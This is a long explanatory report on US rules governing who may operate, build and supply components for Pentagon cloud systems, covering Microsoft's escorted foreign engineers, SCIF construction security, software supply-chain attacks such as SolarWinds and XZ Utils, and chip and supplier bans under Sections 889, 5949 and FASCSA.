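Soon after the first story, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of foreign involvement in the department's cloud services, as Edwards (2025) reported for the trade site Executive Gov. In August, his office told ProPublica that an investigation of technology companies' use of foreign personnel was complete and had produced "a series of possible actions", which a spokesperson declined to describe.

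About a week later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon had sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust". According to ProPublica, such a letter is milder than a cure notice, which can lead the government to end a contract. Hegseth also said the programme "was designed to comply with contracting rules", so he was accusing Microsoft of exposing the department to danger rather than breaking its contract.

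He opened a new investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security, including whether they had put anything unknown into the code. He also required an outside audit of the escort programme. The Department of Defense said the audit would cost taxpayers nothing and would examine the code and other material that Chinese nationals had submitted. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked about the status of the two inquiries in December 2025, and no results from either appear to have come out since. There also seem to be no published results from the audit of contractors' cloud access that the DoD Office of Inspector General began in March 2026.

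This silence is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon could have found nothing, or it could have found something and classified it. Earlier investigations don't help much either. In 2023, Chinese hackers stole about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department through Microsoft's cloud. The federal board that investigated blamed Microsoft's security lapses and did not mention escorts in its report. But Sherman and Coker, who both sat on the board, told ProPublica that they couldn't recall it ever discussing the practice, so the board is unlikely to have ruled out escorting as a cause. Coker has wondered whether escorting might explain some past attacks, but he did not connect it to any particular one.

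A thorough audit would be difficult because the auditors would have to work through years of commands, and a well-made malicious change can look like an ordinary repair. If they found nothing, the level of reassurance would depend on how much of each session Microsoft had recorded.

### The September 2025 revision

Besides its engineers in China, Microsoft had engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere working on Pentagon maintenance. In July 2025, Hegseth wrote that engineers from any foreign country should "NEVER" maintain Pentagon systems, but in August the department told ProPublica that escorted foreigners might still be an "acceptable risk" for some infrastructure work, depending partly on their country of origin. They could view systems but not operate them. That restriction would have changed little, since Microsoft's engineers in China hadn't been entering the commands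 either.

ProPublica reported that the September revision of DISA's guide still allowed engineers from non-adversarial countries to work under escort, but set two conditions on the escorting.

Escorts now had to be technically qualified in the particular code, system or technology they were giving access to. This brought back the condition from NIST's older rule and made it more specific. It also reduced the savings from using escorts, because an American who understands a storage service well enough to supervise its developers would expect a developer's salary and could do some of the repairs alone. The arrangement could still make sense for rare faults, because checking a fix is usually easier than finding the fault.

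Providers also had to keep logs that identified the escort and the engineer, gave the engineer's country of origin, and listed the commands and the changes to settings. An investigator could use these logs to find every change that engineers from a particular country had requested, though the logs couldn't stop a harmful command from running. Under the old arrangement, finding those changes could be hard if a log showed only the American who had entered the command.

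### The December 2025 law

Congress then included a ban in the annual defence act, which became law on December 18, 2025. According to ProPublica, section 1692 requires the defence secretary to prohibit direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Engineers covered by the ban therefore cannot have access even under escort. Summaries of the section differ on whether the ban depends on citizenship or location, but the bill's history offers some clues.

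The House had started with a rule based on citizenship. Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, proposed barring citizens of countries of concern from maintaining, administering, operating or even using Pentagon cloud systems, with or without American supervision. Her text defines direct access to include working through a "proxy", which fits the escort arrangement. Indirect access means obtaining technical information, such as a system's settings, network layout, security controls or access logs, so an engineer who only watched a repair on Teams would have had indirect access.

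Her wording was broad enough to affect people who had nothing to do with maintenance. Permanent residents can enlist in the US military, so a Chinese citizen serving in the army could not have used army e-mail if it ran on a Pentagon cloud. The text was also narrower than its title. The title referred to people who are not citizens of the United States "or allied countries", but the ban applied only to citizens of countries of concern, so an engineer from a country that is neither an ally nor an adversary would not have been covered.

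Stefanik's wording reached section 1616 of the draft House bill, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*. GovWin IQ's December summary of the final section 1692 also described a ban based on citizenship, in terms very close to Stefanik's, but that description may be left over from the draft. The final section's title, as GovWin IQ gives it, refers only to "certain individuals", so the negotiators had removed citizenship from at least the title.

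Other evidence suggests that the law depends on location. ProPublica describes a ban on anyone "based in" China and other adversarial countries, although it also uses the looser word "from", and the inspector general's audit concerns contractors located in such countries. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists section 1692 among the act's restrictions on dealings with entities "in" China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, but that wording describes a whole group of provisions. On balance, the law probably depends on where people are.

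The table compares that reading with Stefanik's proposal. It covers only these bans, so someone they don't exclude may still not meet the Pentagon's separate U.S.-person rule.

| Engineer | Stefanik's proposal | The law, if it depends on location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen in Dublin | Barred | Not barred |
| US citizen in Shanghai | Not barred | Barred |
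| Indian citizen in Bangalore | Not barred | Not barred |

The law would add a new restriction for an American in Shanghai, because DISA's U.S.-person rule doesn't exclude Americans who live abroad. An employer unsure how to read the law can exclude both groups, and GovWin advises contractors to verify the citizenship of everyone who works on Pentagon cloud contracts. A cautious company may therefore apply something close to Stefanik's version, even if Congress dropped it.

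Neither version stops an engineer in India from working under escort. Congress left that question to the Pentagon, but the defence secretary had to brief the congressional defence committees on the changes by June 1, 2026, and must do so again each year for the next three years. ProPublica notes that the annual briefings must cover security incidents and how well the controls are working. The committees, at least, could therefore learn more about escorting than the Pentagon has revealed so far. No account of the first briefing appears to be public.

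### Back to physical escorts

The June 2026 edition of DISA's guide reportedly limits escorting to physical access. A technician without the right background investigation could still enter a data centre to replace a power supply while an authorised employee watches. But an engineer in Bangalore could no longer dictate commands for an IL4 or IL5 system, even to a well-qualified American escort.

This goes further than either the September revision or the December law, because it also bars foreign engineers from friendly countries from working on the systems remotely. It comes close to what Hegseth demanded in July 2025. To maintain its Pentagon services under such a rule, Microsoft would have to employ enough Americans who can make the repairs themselves, as defence officials suggested to Crowley about a decade ago.

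## Why are the rules for building looser than the rules for operating?

DISA's nationality rules cover only people with access to the government's data or the systems that hold it. An engineer in Bangalore or Dublin who writes part of a cloud's storage software but never logs in to the government's copy has neither kind of access, so the rules don't apply to her. Her employer may still check her background when it hires her. It would have to stop her from restarting even one IL4 server, because that requires access to the system. If American staff took over all of Microsoft's work on the Pentagon's cloud, they would still be installing code written by engineers like her.

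InfusionPoints' account of the June 2026 edition brings some developers under the vetting rules, but only those with meaningful electronic access to the system.

The rules are stricter about who can access a system than about who wrote its code, partly because a provider can enforce limits on access. The provider issues every login and can ask for proof of citizenship first. It has much less control over who wrote the code, because a modern cloud contains code from many other companies and from volunteers who may never have given anyone their real names.

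### Three arguments for the looser rule

Defenders of the looser rule can point out that, before a code change goes live, a reviewer can read it, test it on invented data and hold it back for a month if something looks odd.

This is an advantage over a live command, but it has limits. Programmers at a large provider change the code all day, and their reviewers mostly look for honest mistakes. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like one. If a programmer leaves out the line that checks the length of an incoming message, an attacker may be able to take over the machine, and a reviewer who notices the gap will probably assume the programmer forgot. Automatic scanners help most with known kinds of flaw.

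Another argument for looser rules is that builders hold no customer data, although the programs they write can read every file they store once an operator installs them. The builder's lack of access protects better against theft than against sabotage. A spy who relies on a hidden flaw still has to get the files out, which is hard if the network has no connection to the internet, while a saboteur only has to make the program stop working on a chosen date.

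Developers may also see more customer data than the argument assumes. When a program crashes, it can save a copy of its memory, and an engineer who uses that copy to find the fault may see pieces of a customer's data.

Microsoft's Indy Crowley also had a point when he argued that the government already buys software written all over the world. Linux, the operating system on much of the world's cloud hardware, has contributors in dozens of countries, and a provider that accepted only American code would have to replace it. A nationality test for every line of code would therefore be impractical. But this doesn't show whether foreign code is safe, and a test might still be practical for a few critical parts, such as the software that checks passwords or installs updates.

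### The SolarWinds update

The best-known evidence against all three arguments is the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Customers gave Orion broad permissions because a monitoring tool has to connect to the machines it monitors.

In 2019, hackers broke into SolarWinds' network, an attack the US government later attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers planted malicious software on the build server, the machine that turns programmers' source code into a finished program. Whenever the server started to build Orion, the malicious software swapped one source file for a version with a back door, then put the original back, so SolarWinds' programmers could read their own code and find nothing wrong.

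The company signed the altered updates with its genuine digital signature and began releasing them in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. The back door stayed inactive for about two weeks on each network before it contacted the hackers, who then chose which victims to pursue. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among those the hackers pursued. FireEye, a security company, discovered the back door in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

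A spy working as an administrator at one of those agencies could hardly have had better access, and would have reached only that agency's systems. The attack therefore undermines the idea that people outside a live system can do it little harm. It is weaker evidence for nationality rules, because the hackers did not work for SolarWinds. The company could have employed only American citizens and still shipped the back door.

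The back door found in XZ Utils in 2024 is a closer test of rules about people. XZ Utils is a free compression tool found on most Linux systems. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan had helped maintain it for more than two years and had earned enough trust to publish new versions, two of which contained the back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it before those versions had spread widely, after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Vetting might have helped, since Jia Tan was effectively an insider. But nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or even whether it was one person, so anyone applying a nationality rule would have had no known nationality to check.

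### Who may build a secure room

US officials do care who constructs some buildings, and they have good reason to. In 1979, the United States began building an embassy in Moscow with Soviet workers and Soviet-made concrete sections. The Americans found listening devices inside the concrete and stopped work in 1985.

The strictest published rules cover sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or whole buildings for intelligence that officials restrict more tightly than its classification alone would require. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the policy in a directive known as ICD 705. That directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires agencies to process such intelligence only in a SCIF that an accrediting official has approved beforehand. According to the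 Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), neither Secret nor Top Secret data needs a SCIF on the basis of classification alone. The rules therefore matter for the intelligence agencies' most sensitive clouds, but not for an ordinary IL6 service.

Inside the United States, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) reserve design and construction for American companies using U.S. persons. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's more detailed *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) favor citizens but allow other U.S. persons, and require the accrediting official to arrange extra precautions for anyone who is not a citizen. The official can also approve foreign-owned contractors and workers who are not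 U.S. persons, and ODNI's *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist* has boxes for both exceptions.

The builders generally don't need a security clearance. Rafael, the Brazilian engineer with a green card, could put up wallboard for a new SCIF in Virginia if the accrediting official was satisfied with the precautions. He could not administer an IL6 cloud, even though it holds less sensitive information. So even in this exceptional case, the rules for building are looser than the rules for operating. The Department of Defense has a stricter rule for the people who install the alarms, who must be US citizens.

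The rules are much tighter abroad. For sites outside embassies and other diplomatic premises, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires American firms and citizens for general construction, though the accrediting official may allow foreign workers on military bases. It bans workers from countries that the State Department considers critical technical threats or lists as prohibited. Only Americans with a clearance may do the finishing work, such as closing up walls, fitting trim and painting. This is sensible, because whoever closes a wall is the last person to see inside it. These workers need a Secret clearance in the countries with the lowest threat rating and Top Secret elsewhere.

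### What goes into a construction security plan

Each project has a site security manager, who writes a construction security plan. The accrediting official must approve the plan before anyone awards the building contract. Brown, Ramirez and Bonham (2026), in *Concept to Clearance*, a presentation by designers at the engineering company AECOM, list its headings. Besides basic facts such as the location and dates, the plan contains:

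- a risk assessment, and a description of the neighbouring rooms and the layers of security around the site
- rules for handling drawings and other documents
- arrangements for buying, shipping and storing materials
- rules for construction workers, and for guarding the site.

The drawings need protection because they would show a spy where to put a device. ODNI forbids sending unencrypted SCIF plans over unprotected systems. The Department of Defense tells planners not to label the room as a SCIF and suggests a name such as "Controlled Area" instead.

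ODNI also bars the general contractor from employing the site security manager, to avoid a conflict of interest. Cloud providers, by contrast, hire their own assessors.

### Watching workers and materials

At a site in the United States, the security manager makes regular inspections and can add identity checks, vehicle inspections and random searches. Overseas, the manager must keep a list of every worker. Workers without a clearance provide personal details, proof of citizenship and, where local law allows, fingerprints. If a worker leaves under unusual circumstances, the accrediting official reviews the case for signs of spying.

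Specialists called construction surveillance technicians watch workers who have no clearance. They hold Top Secret clearances and have training in both surveillance and the building trades, so they know what a normal job looks like. They observe workers installing pipes and cables across the SCIF's perimeter, and are present when workers fill trenches. A cleared escort can't replace them without the same training and experience. Microsoft's digital escorts had a similar task, but many lacked the technical knowledge for it. In the United States, a site needs these technicians only if the accrediting official asks for them.

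The rules for building materials abroad depend on whether staff can inspect the materials. With approval, staff may buy an inspectable item locally and then check it by an approved method. Some sites have X-ray machines large enough for a whole pallet. An item they can't inspect must normally come by secure transport from the United States or another approved source. If a courier loses sight of the shipment, the builders can't use it in the SCIF.

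Staff can also choose materials unpredictably, so that a spy at the factory would have to bug a great many boards to be confident that one reached the SCIF. Americans with clearances may buy goods they can't inspect off the shelf, typically choosing among three or more suppliers without advance notice and without saying what the goods are for. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns them against repeatedly using the same shops, because a foreign intelligence service might notice. They may also randomly pick materials for the SCIF from the general materials for a larger building, up to 35% in countries with the lowest threat rating and 25% elsewhere, unless they can inspect each item, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

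Random selection works much less well for software. Copying a back door takes no effort, so the hackers could put one in every copy of an Orion update and decide later which customers to attack.

### When builders enter a working SCIF

Renovation can bring builders into a SCIF that is in use. ODNI then requires them to hold clearances at the SCIF's level or have an escort who does. If a barrier separates them from the working area, escorts may not need that level of clearance.

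Agencies are about to do a lot of this work. A January 2025 memorandum from the Director of National Intelligence requires all SCIFs in the United States to meet the current standards by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). In *Leasing SCIF Space*, a law firm's guide for landlords and contractors, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) expect many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild. The main changes they describe concern shielding to stop radio signals from escaping. They mention no change in who may build.

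### An ordinary government data centre

DISA applies FedRAMP's physical security requirements to data centres that hold unclassified Pentagon data. IL2 and IL4 sites must meet the requirements for moderate-impact systems, and IL5 sites must meet the ones for high-impact systems, with some Pentagon additions at IL4 and IL5. These requirements deal mainly with the finished building, such as who can enter and how staff record visitors and handle deliveries. They include no general nationality test for construction workers. A provider could therefore install IL5 servers in a building that an ordinary construction crew built, as long as it secures the building before the data arrives.

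At IL6, a data centre on the department's own premises must be a secure room that officials have approved for storing Secret material in the open, which is a higher standard but does not require a SCIF.

The difference between the building rules for a SCIF and a data centre makes some sense, because people discuss secrets aloud in a SCIF. A microphone in the wall of a data centre would mostly record fan noise, and encryption protects much of the data on the centre's disks and cables. A hidden device could still pick up signals from the equipment or help someone cut the power, but attacking the software would usually be easier.

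### Controls that reach the programmer

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes one for people who write software, SA-21. It requires the developer of a chosen system or component to have suitable access authorisations and to meet further screening criteria. NIST's examples include clearances, background checks, citizenship and nationality. The developer may have to supply a list of everyone who works on the product so that the customer can check them.

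SA-21 is less strict than this sounds, because each organisation decides which products the control covers and what the criteria are. NIST includes it only in its baseline for high-impact systems. NIST also intends it for outside developers. An organisation's own programmers come under PS-3, which applies only when a person is about to get access. A provider's own employee who writes code without ever logging in could therefore be covered by neither control.

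Other controls check the code rather than its author. With code signing, the provider uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each release. The customer's computers can then refuse any file that lacks a valid signature or was altered after signing. This stops an attacker who tampers with an update on its way to the customer, but it did not stop the Orion back door, because SolarWinds signed the file after the hackers had changed it.

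Many companies also require a second person to approve each change, so a programmer who wants to plant a flaw has to fool or recruit a colleague. The reviewer usually works on the same program, so is better placed than most digital escorts to judge the change. But if both work in China, the authorities there could pressure both. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring at least one reviewer outside the programmer's country.

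Reproducible builds address the weakness that the SolarWinds hackers exploited. The provider arranges its tools so that the same source code always produces the same file, down to the last bit. Two teams can then build the program on separate machines and compare the results. If hackers have altered the program on one machine, the files won't match. The method doesn't help if the flaw is in the source code, because both machines will build the same bad program, so it works best together with a careful second review of the code.

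### One patch on its way to a classified cloud

Meera, an invented programmer, is an Indian citizen in Bangalore who works for an American cloud provider. She writes a patch for a bug in the storage software, which the company runs in both its commercial cloud and its IL6 cloud. The table shows a plausible route for her patch under DISA's January 2025 rules, assuming no contract adds stricter ones. Providers differ in the details.

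| Step | Whom the government's rules require the provider to vet | What people or machines check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Meera writes the patch | Nobody, unless the provider applies SA-21 or PS-3 to her work | Automatic tests and scans for common flaws |
| 2. A colleague reviews it | Nobody, with the same exception | Whether the change does what Meera says it does |
| 3. A server builds the program | The server's administrators, if it is part of the authorised system | Whether a second server produces the same file, if the provider uses reproducible builds |
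| 4. The provider signs the file | The people who control the key, if the signing system is part of the authorised system | Whether the reviewer approved the change and the tests passed |
| 5. The commercial cloud runs it | Nobody | Crashes, delays and unusual network traffic |
| 6. Staff copy it to the classified network | US citizens with a Secret clearance and at least a Tier 3 investigation | The signature, and a scan for known malicious software |
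| 7. Operators install it at IL6 | US citizens with the same clearance and investigation | How it behaves on a test machine, then on a few live ones |

Step 6 is the first step at which the government can be sure that the people doing the work have been vetted. By then, the staff usually have a finished program, which is much harder to read than source code. The signature confirms where the file came from, but the staff can't easily tell whether Meera put something in it.

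Suppose somebody forces Meera to hide a flaw in the program. If the flaw is meant to send files out of the classified network, the operators may notice the attempt. But if it is meant to shut down the storage service on a certain date, the program can pass every test until then, and the clearances at steps 6 and 7 would make no difference.

Her colleague at step 2 has the best chance of catching the flaw. A provider could have a vetted American approve any patch bound for IL6, and have a vetted team rebuild the program from the approved source. That would cost less than replacing Meera, because an expert can usually read a patch faster than a colleague can write one. The review would be hardest to protect in an emergency. When criminals are already exploiting a bug, the provider may want to finish all seven steps within a day, and could easily save time by reading the code less carefully.

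## Which components and suppliers are barred?

The server that runs Meera's patch has a processor, memory and a network card from different companies, and each of those contains parts from other companies. Suppose an American cloud provider buys such a server in early 2028 for its government cloud. US law bars some suppliers and products, though it has no general nationality test for the factory workers who made the server. Congress may bar a company by name in a statute or ban one kind of part from particular makers. It has also authorized officials to exclude a supplier they consider too risky.

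### Companies named in a statute

Section 889 of the 2019 defence act names five Chinese companies and covers their subsidiaries and affiliates. Huawei and ZTE make telecommunications equipment, Hytera makes radios, and Hikvision and Dahua make security cameras. Equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua is covered only if it is for purposes such as public safety or guarding government buildings. The defence secretary can add other companies with ties to the Chinese government.

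Since August 2019, the section has prohibited agencies from buying equipment or services in which the barred equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, it has also prohibited them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment, even in work unrelated to the government.

The ban on use reaches much further. If the provider's sales office in Nairobi has a Huawei router, the first ban doesn't stop the provider from selling the service, because the server in Virginia contains nothing from Huawei. But the provider uses Huawei equipment, so an agency can't sign a contract with it unless an exception or waiver applies. One exception covers connections to another company's network, such as phone roaming, which matters because many foreign phone companies run on Huawei equipment. The ban may also not apply if the Nairobi office belongs to a separately incorporated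 affiliate, because the ban covers the company that signs the contract.

In June 2026, the FAR Council, which writes the federal government's purchasing rules, proposed narrowing what counts as using barred equipment. According to *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026), an article on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, the new text would exempt commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services and employees' personal equipment. Under that text, an engineer's own Huawei phone would not put the provider's contract at risk. The comment period closed in July, and the rule still appears to be a proposal.

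The Pentagon also keeps a much longer list of "Chinese military companies", known as the 1260H list. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) reports that Congress requires at least 10% of the computers and printers the Pentagon acquires in the 2026 fiscal year to come from manufacturers outside this list and certain others, rising to 100% by 2029. The rule applies to the computer's manufacturer, so it would not exclude an American-made server with Chinese memory chips. It may not affect rented clouds, since the cloud provider acquires the servers.

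### Chips from three Chinese makers

From December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the 2023 defence act bars agencies from buying electronic products or services that include semiconductor chips from certain companies. The companies currently named are SMIC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The commerce and defence secretaries can add chipmakers they find have ties to the government of a country of concern.

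Congress set the start date, but the detailed regulation is unfinished. The FAR Council proposed *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) in February, accepted comments until April 20, and does not seem to have issued a final version.

The proposal covers purchases of any size, because even a cheap device can contain a barred chip. It leaves out most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, but includes commercial IT services. It therefore seems to apply to a cloud provider's own servers as well as those an agency buys.

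For "critical systems", mainly national security systems, agencies also may not buy electronic products that use other products containing barred chips. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground station that has no barred chips itself but controls a drone containing one.

Whether the ban applies depends on the date of purchase. If the provider buys a server with CXMT memory in November 2027, it can keep the server and even replace a failed module with another from CXMT, but the ban applies if it buys the same server in January 2028. A commercial product with no alternative source gets an extra year, until December 23, 2028. An agency head can also grant a renewable waiver of up to two years if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm critical national security interests.

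The FAR Council justifies the ban by arguing that an adversary could put a back door into a chip during production, and that finding it becomes far harder once the chip is inside a finished product. It gives no example of a back door in any of the three makers' chips. It also cites the chip shortage during the COVID-19 pandemic and eight major ransomware attacks on the chip industry in 2022. These events show that the chip supply is fragile, which is a reason to avoid depending on an adversary, but they are not evidence of tampering.

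### Excluding a supplier case by case

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets officials exclude a supplier without waiting for Congress to ban its products by statute, which can take years. An interagency council studies suppliers and recommends action. The secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can then turn a recommendation into an order, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). An order can stop agencies from buying a product and require them to remove it from systems already in use. The act covers software, hardware and cloud services, so an order could exclude an entire cloud provider.

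The act also lets the head of a single agency exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases through a "covered procurement action". The Pentagon has a similar power under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers purchases for national security systems, and used it in 2026 against Anthropic, an American AI company.

| | FASCSA order | FASCSA procurement action | 10 U.S.C. 3252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One of the three officials above, for the agencies or systems in their charge | The head of an agency | The defence secretary or the head of a military department |
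| What it affects | New purchases, and systems already in use | New purchases by that agency | Purchases for national security systems |
| Notice to the supplier | Notice and 30 days to respond | The same, unless urgency justifies a delay | The statute requires none in advance |
| Review | A federal appeals court in Washington | The same court | The Pentagon can rule out a bid protest by restricting disclosure |

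A bid protest is a formal challenge to a contract decision.

The legal tests also differ slightly. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. FASCSA covers threats from "any person", and its definition expressly includes extracting data. Before using section 3252, the official must find in writing that the step is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. An agency head must make similar findings for a FASCSA procurement action.

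In September 2025, almost seven years after FASCSA became law, the director of national intelligence published the first public order under it. The order, effective from July 11, concerns Acronis, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. It excludes Acronis from purchases by the intelligence agencies and requires them to remove its products from their systems and from systems that hold sensitive compartmented information. It also covers Acronis's affiliates, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Other agencies can adopt the order, which has no end date.

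The order gives no reason for the exclusion, as the National Law Review points out, so outsiders can't judge whether it was justified. The main advantage of deciding case by case is that officials can exclude a company like Acronis, a Swiss firm that a list of Chinese or Russian companies would probably have missed. Acronis appears to be the only company under a published order. Other companies could be under orders too, because officials may put an order in a particular solicitation instead of on the government's contracting website.

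The council that studies suppliers gets some of its information from other agencies, which are already required to share it. The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would keep that requirement but move it to another part of the purchasing rules. An agency must report when it has a reasonable basis to conclude that a supplier or product poses a substantial supply-chain risk, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*.

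### One server, part by part

The table shows how these rules would apply to the invented server from early 2028 onward if the FAR Council adopts its chip proposal unchanged and no waiver or exception applies.

| Part | Supplier in this example | Which rule reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Designed in California, made in Taiwan | None. Section 5949 would if SMIC had made it |
| Memory | An American brand, with chips from CXMT | Section 5949 |
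| Network card | An American company, with a small power chip made by SMIC | Section 5949. Section 889 would too if Huawei or ZTE had made the card |
| Firmware | A Taiwanese software company | None, unless officials exclude the company or its product |
| Open-source software | Linux and hundreds of smaller packages | None, unless officials exclude a particular product |

Congress has passed no general rule on where firmware, the basic software stored in hardware, can come from. Firmware starts before the operating system and can control much of what the machine does, so a back door in it would be unusually hard to detect or remove. The rules on chips and telecommunications equipment mostly concern who made the hardware. Congress has also barred some software by name, including products from the Russian security firm Kaspersky and the Chinese-owned video app TikTok.

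Open-source software is even harder to fit into these rules, because often no company sells it. Huawei employees regularly contribute to Linux, for example. Section 889 covers telecommunications and video equipment and related services, so it does not obviously apply to a few hundred lines of their code in an operating system with thousands of other contributors.

The restrictions are somewhat uneven, since a power chip worth a few cents could keep a server out of a government cloud, while almost anyone could supply the firmware that starts it.

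### How duties pass down the supply chain

The provider did not choose the power chip. It bought the server from a manufacturer, which bought the network card from another company, which bought the chip from a distributor. An agency has a contract only with the provider, so the agency's rules reach the distributor only if each company writes them into its contract with its supplier.

Under the current rules, a contractor must require its subcontractors to follow Section 889's ban on supplying barred equipment, but not its ban on using that equipment. The server manufacturer could therefore have Huawei routers in its offices and still sell to the provider. For Section 5949, the FAR Council proposes a clause that contractors would have to include in every subcontract for electronic products and services.

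Before bidding, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the origin of its chips and certify that its products contain no barred chips. The FAR Council suggests checking government and suppliers' websites or using tools that trace supply chains. If the origin is still unclear, the company would have to ask its suppliers, who may have to ask their own.

The FAR Council's June 2026 proposal would set a weaker standard for all the supply-chain bans it brings together. It defines a reasonable inquiry as looking at information the company already has, with no audit required. Hogan Lovells' *FAR Council Releases Multiple RFO Proposed Rules* confirms that contractors would not have to gather outside information. This fits poorly with the February proposal, which would have a provider with no information about its power chips start asking for it. Under the June standard, that provider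 might have nothing to look at.

Even a company that asks may not find out which factory made a chip. SMIC makes chips for other companies, and the label usually shows the brand rather than the factory. A distributor may have bought the part from another distributor without knowing it would end up in a government server. If one company in the chain is mistaken or lies, every later buyer can sign a false certificate in good faith.

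The government's cost estimate suggests that many of these inquiries will be shallow. The FAR Council expects about 45,900 contractors to make one each year, and assumes that each has five subcontractors or suppliers, or 229,500 in all. It estimates that these suppliers will spend $87.2 million a year, or about $380 each. That would pay for a few hours of e-mails and searches, but not for tracing every chip on a circuit board. The Council expects the whole rule to cost about $530 million in the first year and $1.86 billion over ten years. These figures are rough, because the government has little information on how many products contain the barred chips.

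Under the February proposal, a contractor that discovers a barred chip after winning a contract has 72 hours to report it, although the statute would have allowed up to 60 days. A contractor that reports on time is protected from civil liability, but if it made the product itself, it must also show that it made a thorough effort to find and remove such chips. According to Crowell & Moring, the December 2025 defence act also lets the Pentagon temporarily waive certain other sourcing rules for contractors that find a forbidden source through their tracing systems and promptly disclose it.

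### Component inventories and NIST's controls

An inventory could make these questions easier to answer. A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, typically with their suppliers, versions and relationships to each other. A hardware bill of materials does the same for chips and other parts. With a complete hardware bill of materials for the network card, the provider could check for SMIC in a few seconds.

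The FAR Council considered requiring hardware inventories to back up the certificates for Section 5949 but decided against it, citing the electronics industry's current use of such inventories and the likely extra cost. It may still require them in the future. For now, agencies will mostly rely on what companies certify.

An inventory is useful only if its entries are accurate, and whoever compiles the hardware list for the network card still has to find out who made the power chip. Software is easier in one respect, because a tool can often detect the packages in a program automatically. But a software inventory normally names the project or company behind a package, not the programmers or their countries. It would have listed the back-doored release of XZ Utils as an ordinary compression tool. Once Andres Freund had found the back door, an organisation with good inventories could have identified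 its affected machines almost at once. Inventories are most useful for this kind of search, which has little to do with the supplier's nationality.

NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a family for supply chains. Its standard sets of controls for federal systems, at every impact level, include a plan for managing supply-chain risk, inspections for tampering, and measures to keep out counterfeit parts. The moderate and high sets add reviews of suppliers, and the high set also adds a programme for protecting components against tampering. Another control, CM-8, requires an inventory of the system's components, but each organisation decides how detailed it should be, so an inventory might list a server and its network card but not the chips on the card.

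Under SR-4, the control that deals most directly with origin, an organisation records where its components came from and who has handled them. NIST includes SR-4 in none of its standard sets of controls, so it applies only if an agency or provider chooses it. The United States therefore has no general requirement to record where parts came from, even though it has detailed bans on parts based on their origin.

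### China's limits on foreign chips

China restricts American chips in much the same way. In May 2023, after a security review, its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from Micron, an American memory maker. In purchasing guidance published later that year, the government told official bodies to choose "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems. The first list of approved processors contained only Chinese companies' products, so it excluded Intel and AMD.

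The restrictions then reached AI data centres. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed, or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

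China's reasons resemble the American ones. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned the American AI chipmaker Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in a chip made for China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Both governments have published more about the potential risks of foreign chips than about actual incidents. Each also wants to support its own chip industry, so a ban by either is weak evidence that the other country's chips are unsafe.

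Section 5949 lets American agencies buy chips from any country unless the maker is on a prohibited list, while the Chinese guidance requires state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips. The Chinese rule is simpler to enforce, because buyers only have to identify approved products rather than rule out forbidden ones. It is also more disruptive, especially for partly equipped data centres that have to remove working chips, whereas Section 5949 does not affect existing equipment.

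### Changes in the 2027 defence bill

Congress is considering more sourcing bans and new ways of managing supply-chain risk in the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final text, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and a change of control in both chambers in January adds to the uncertainty.

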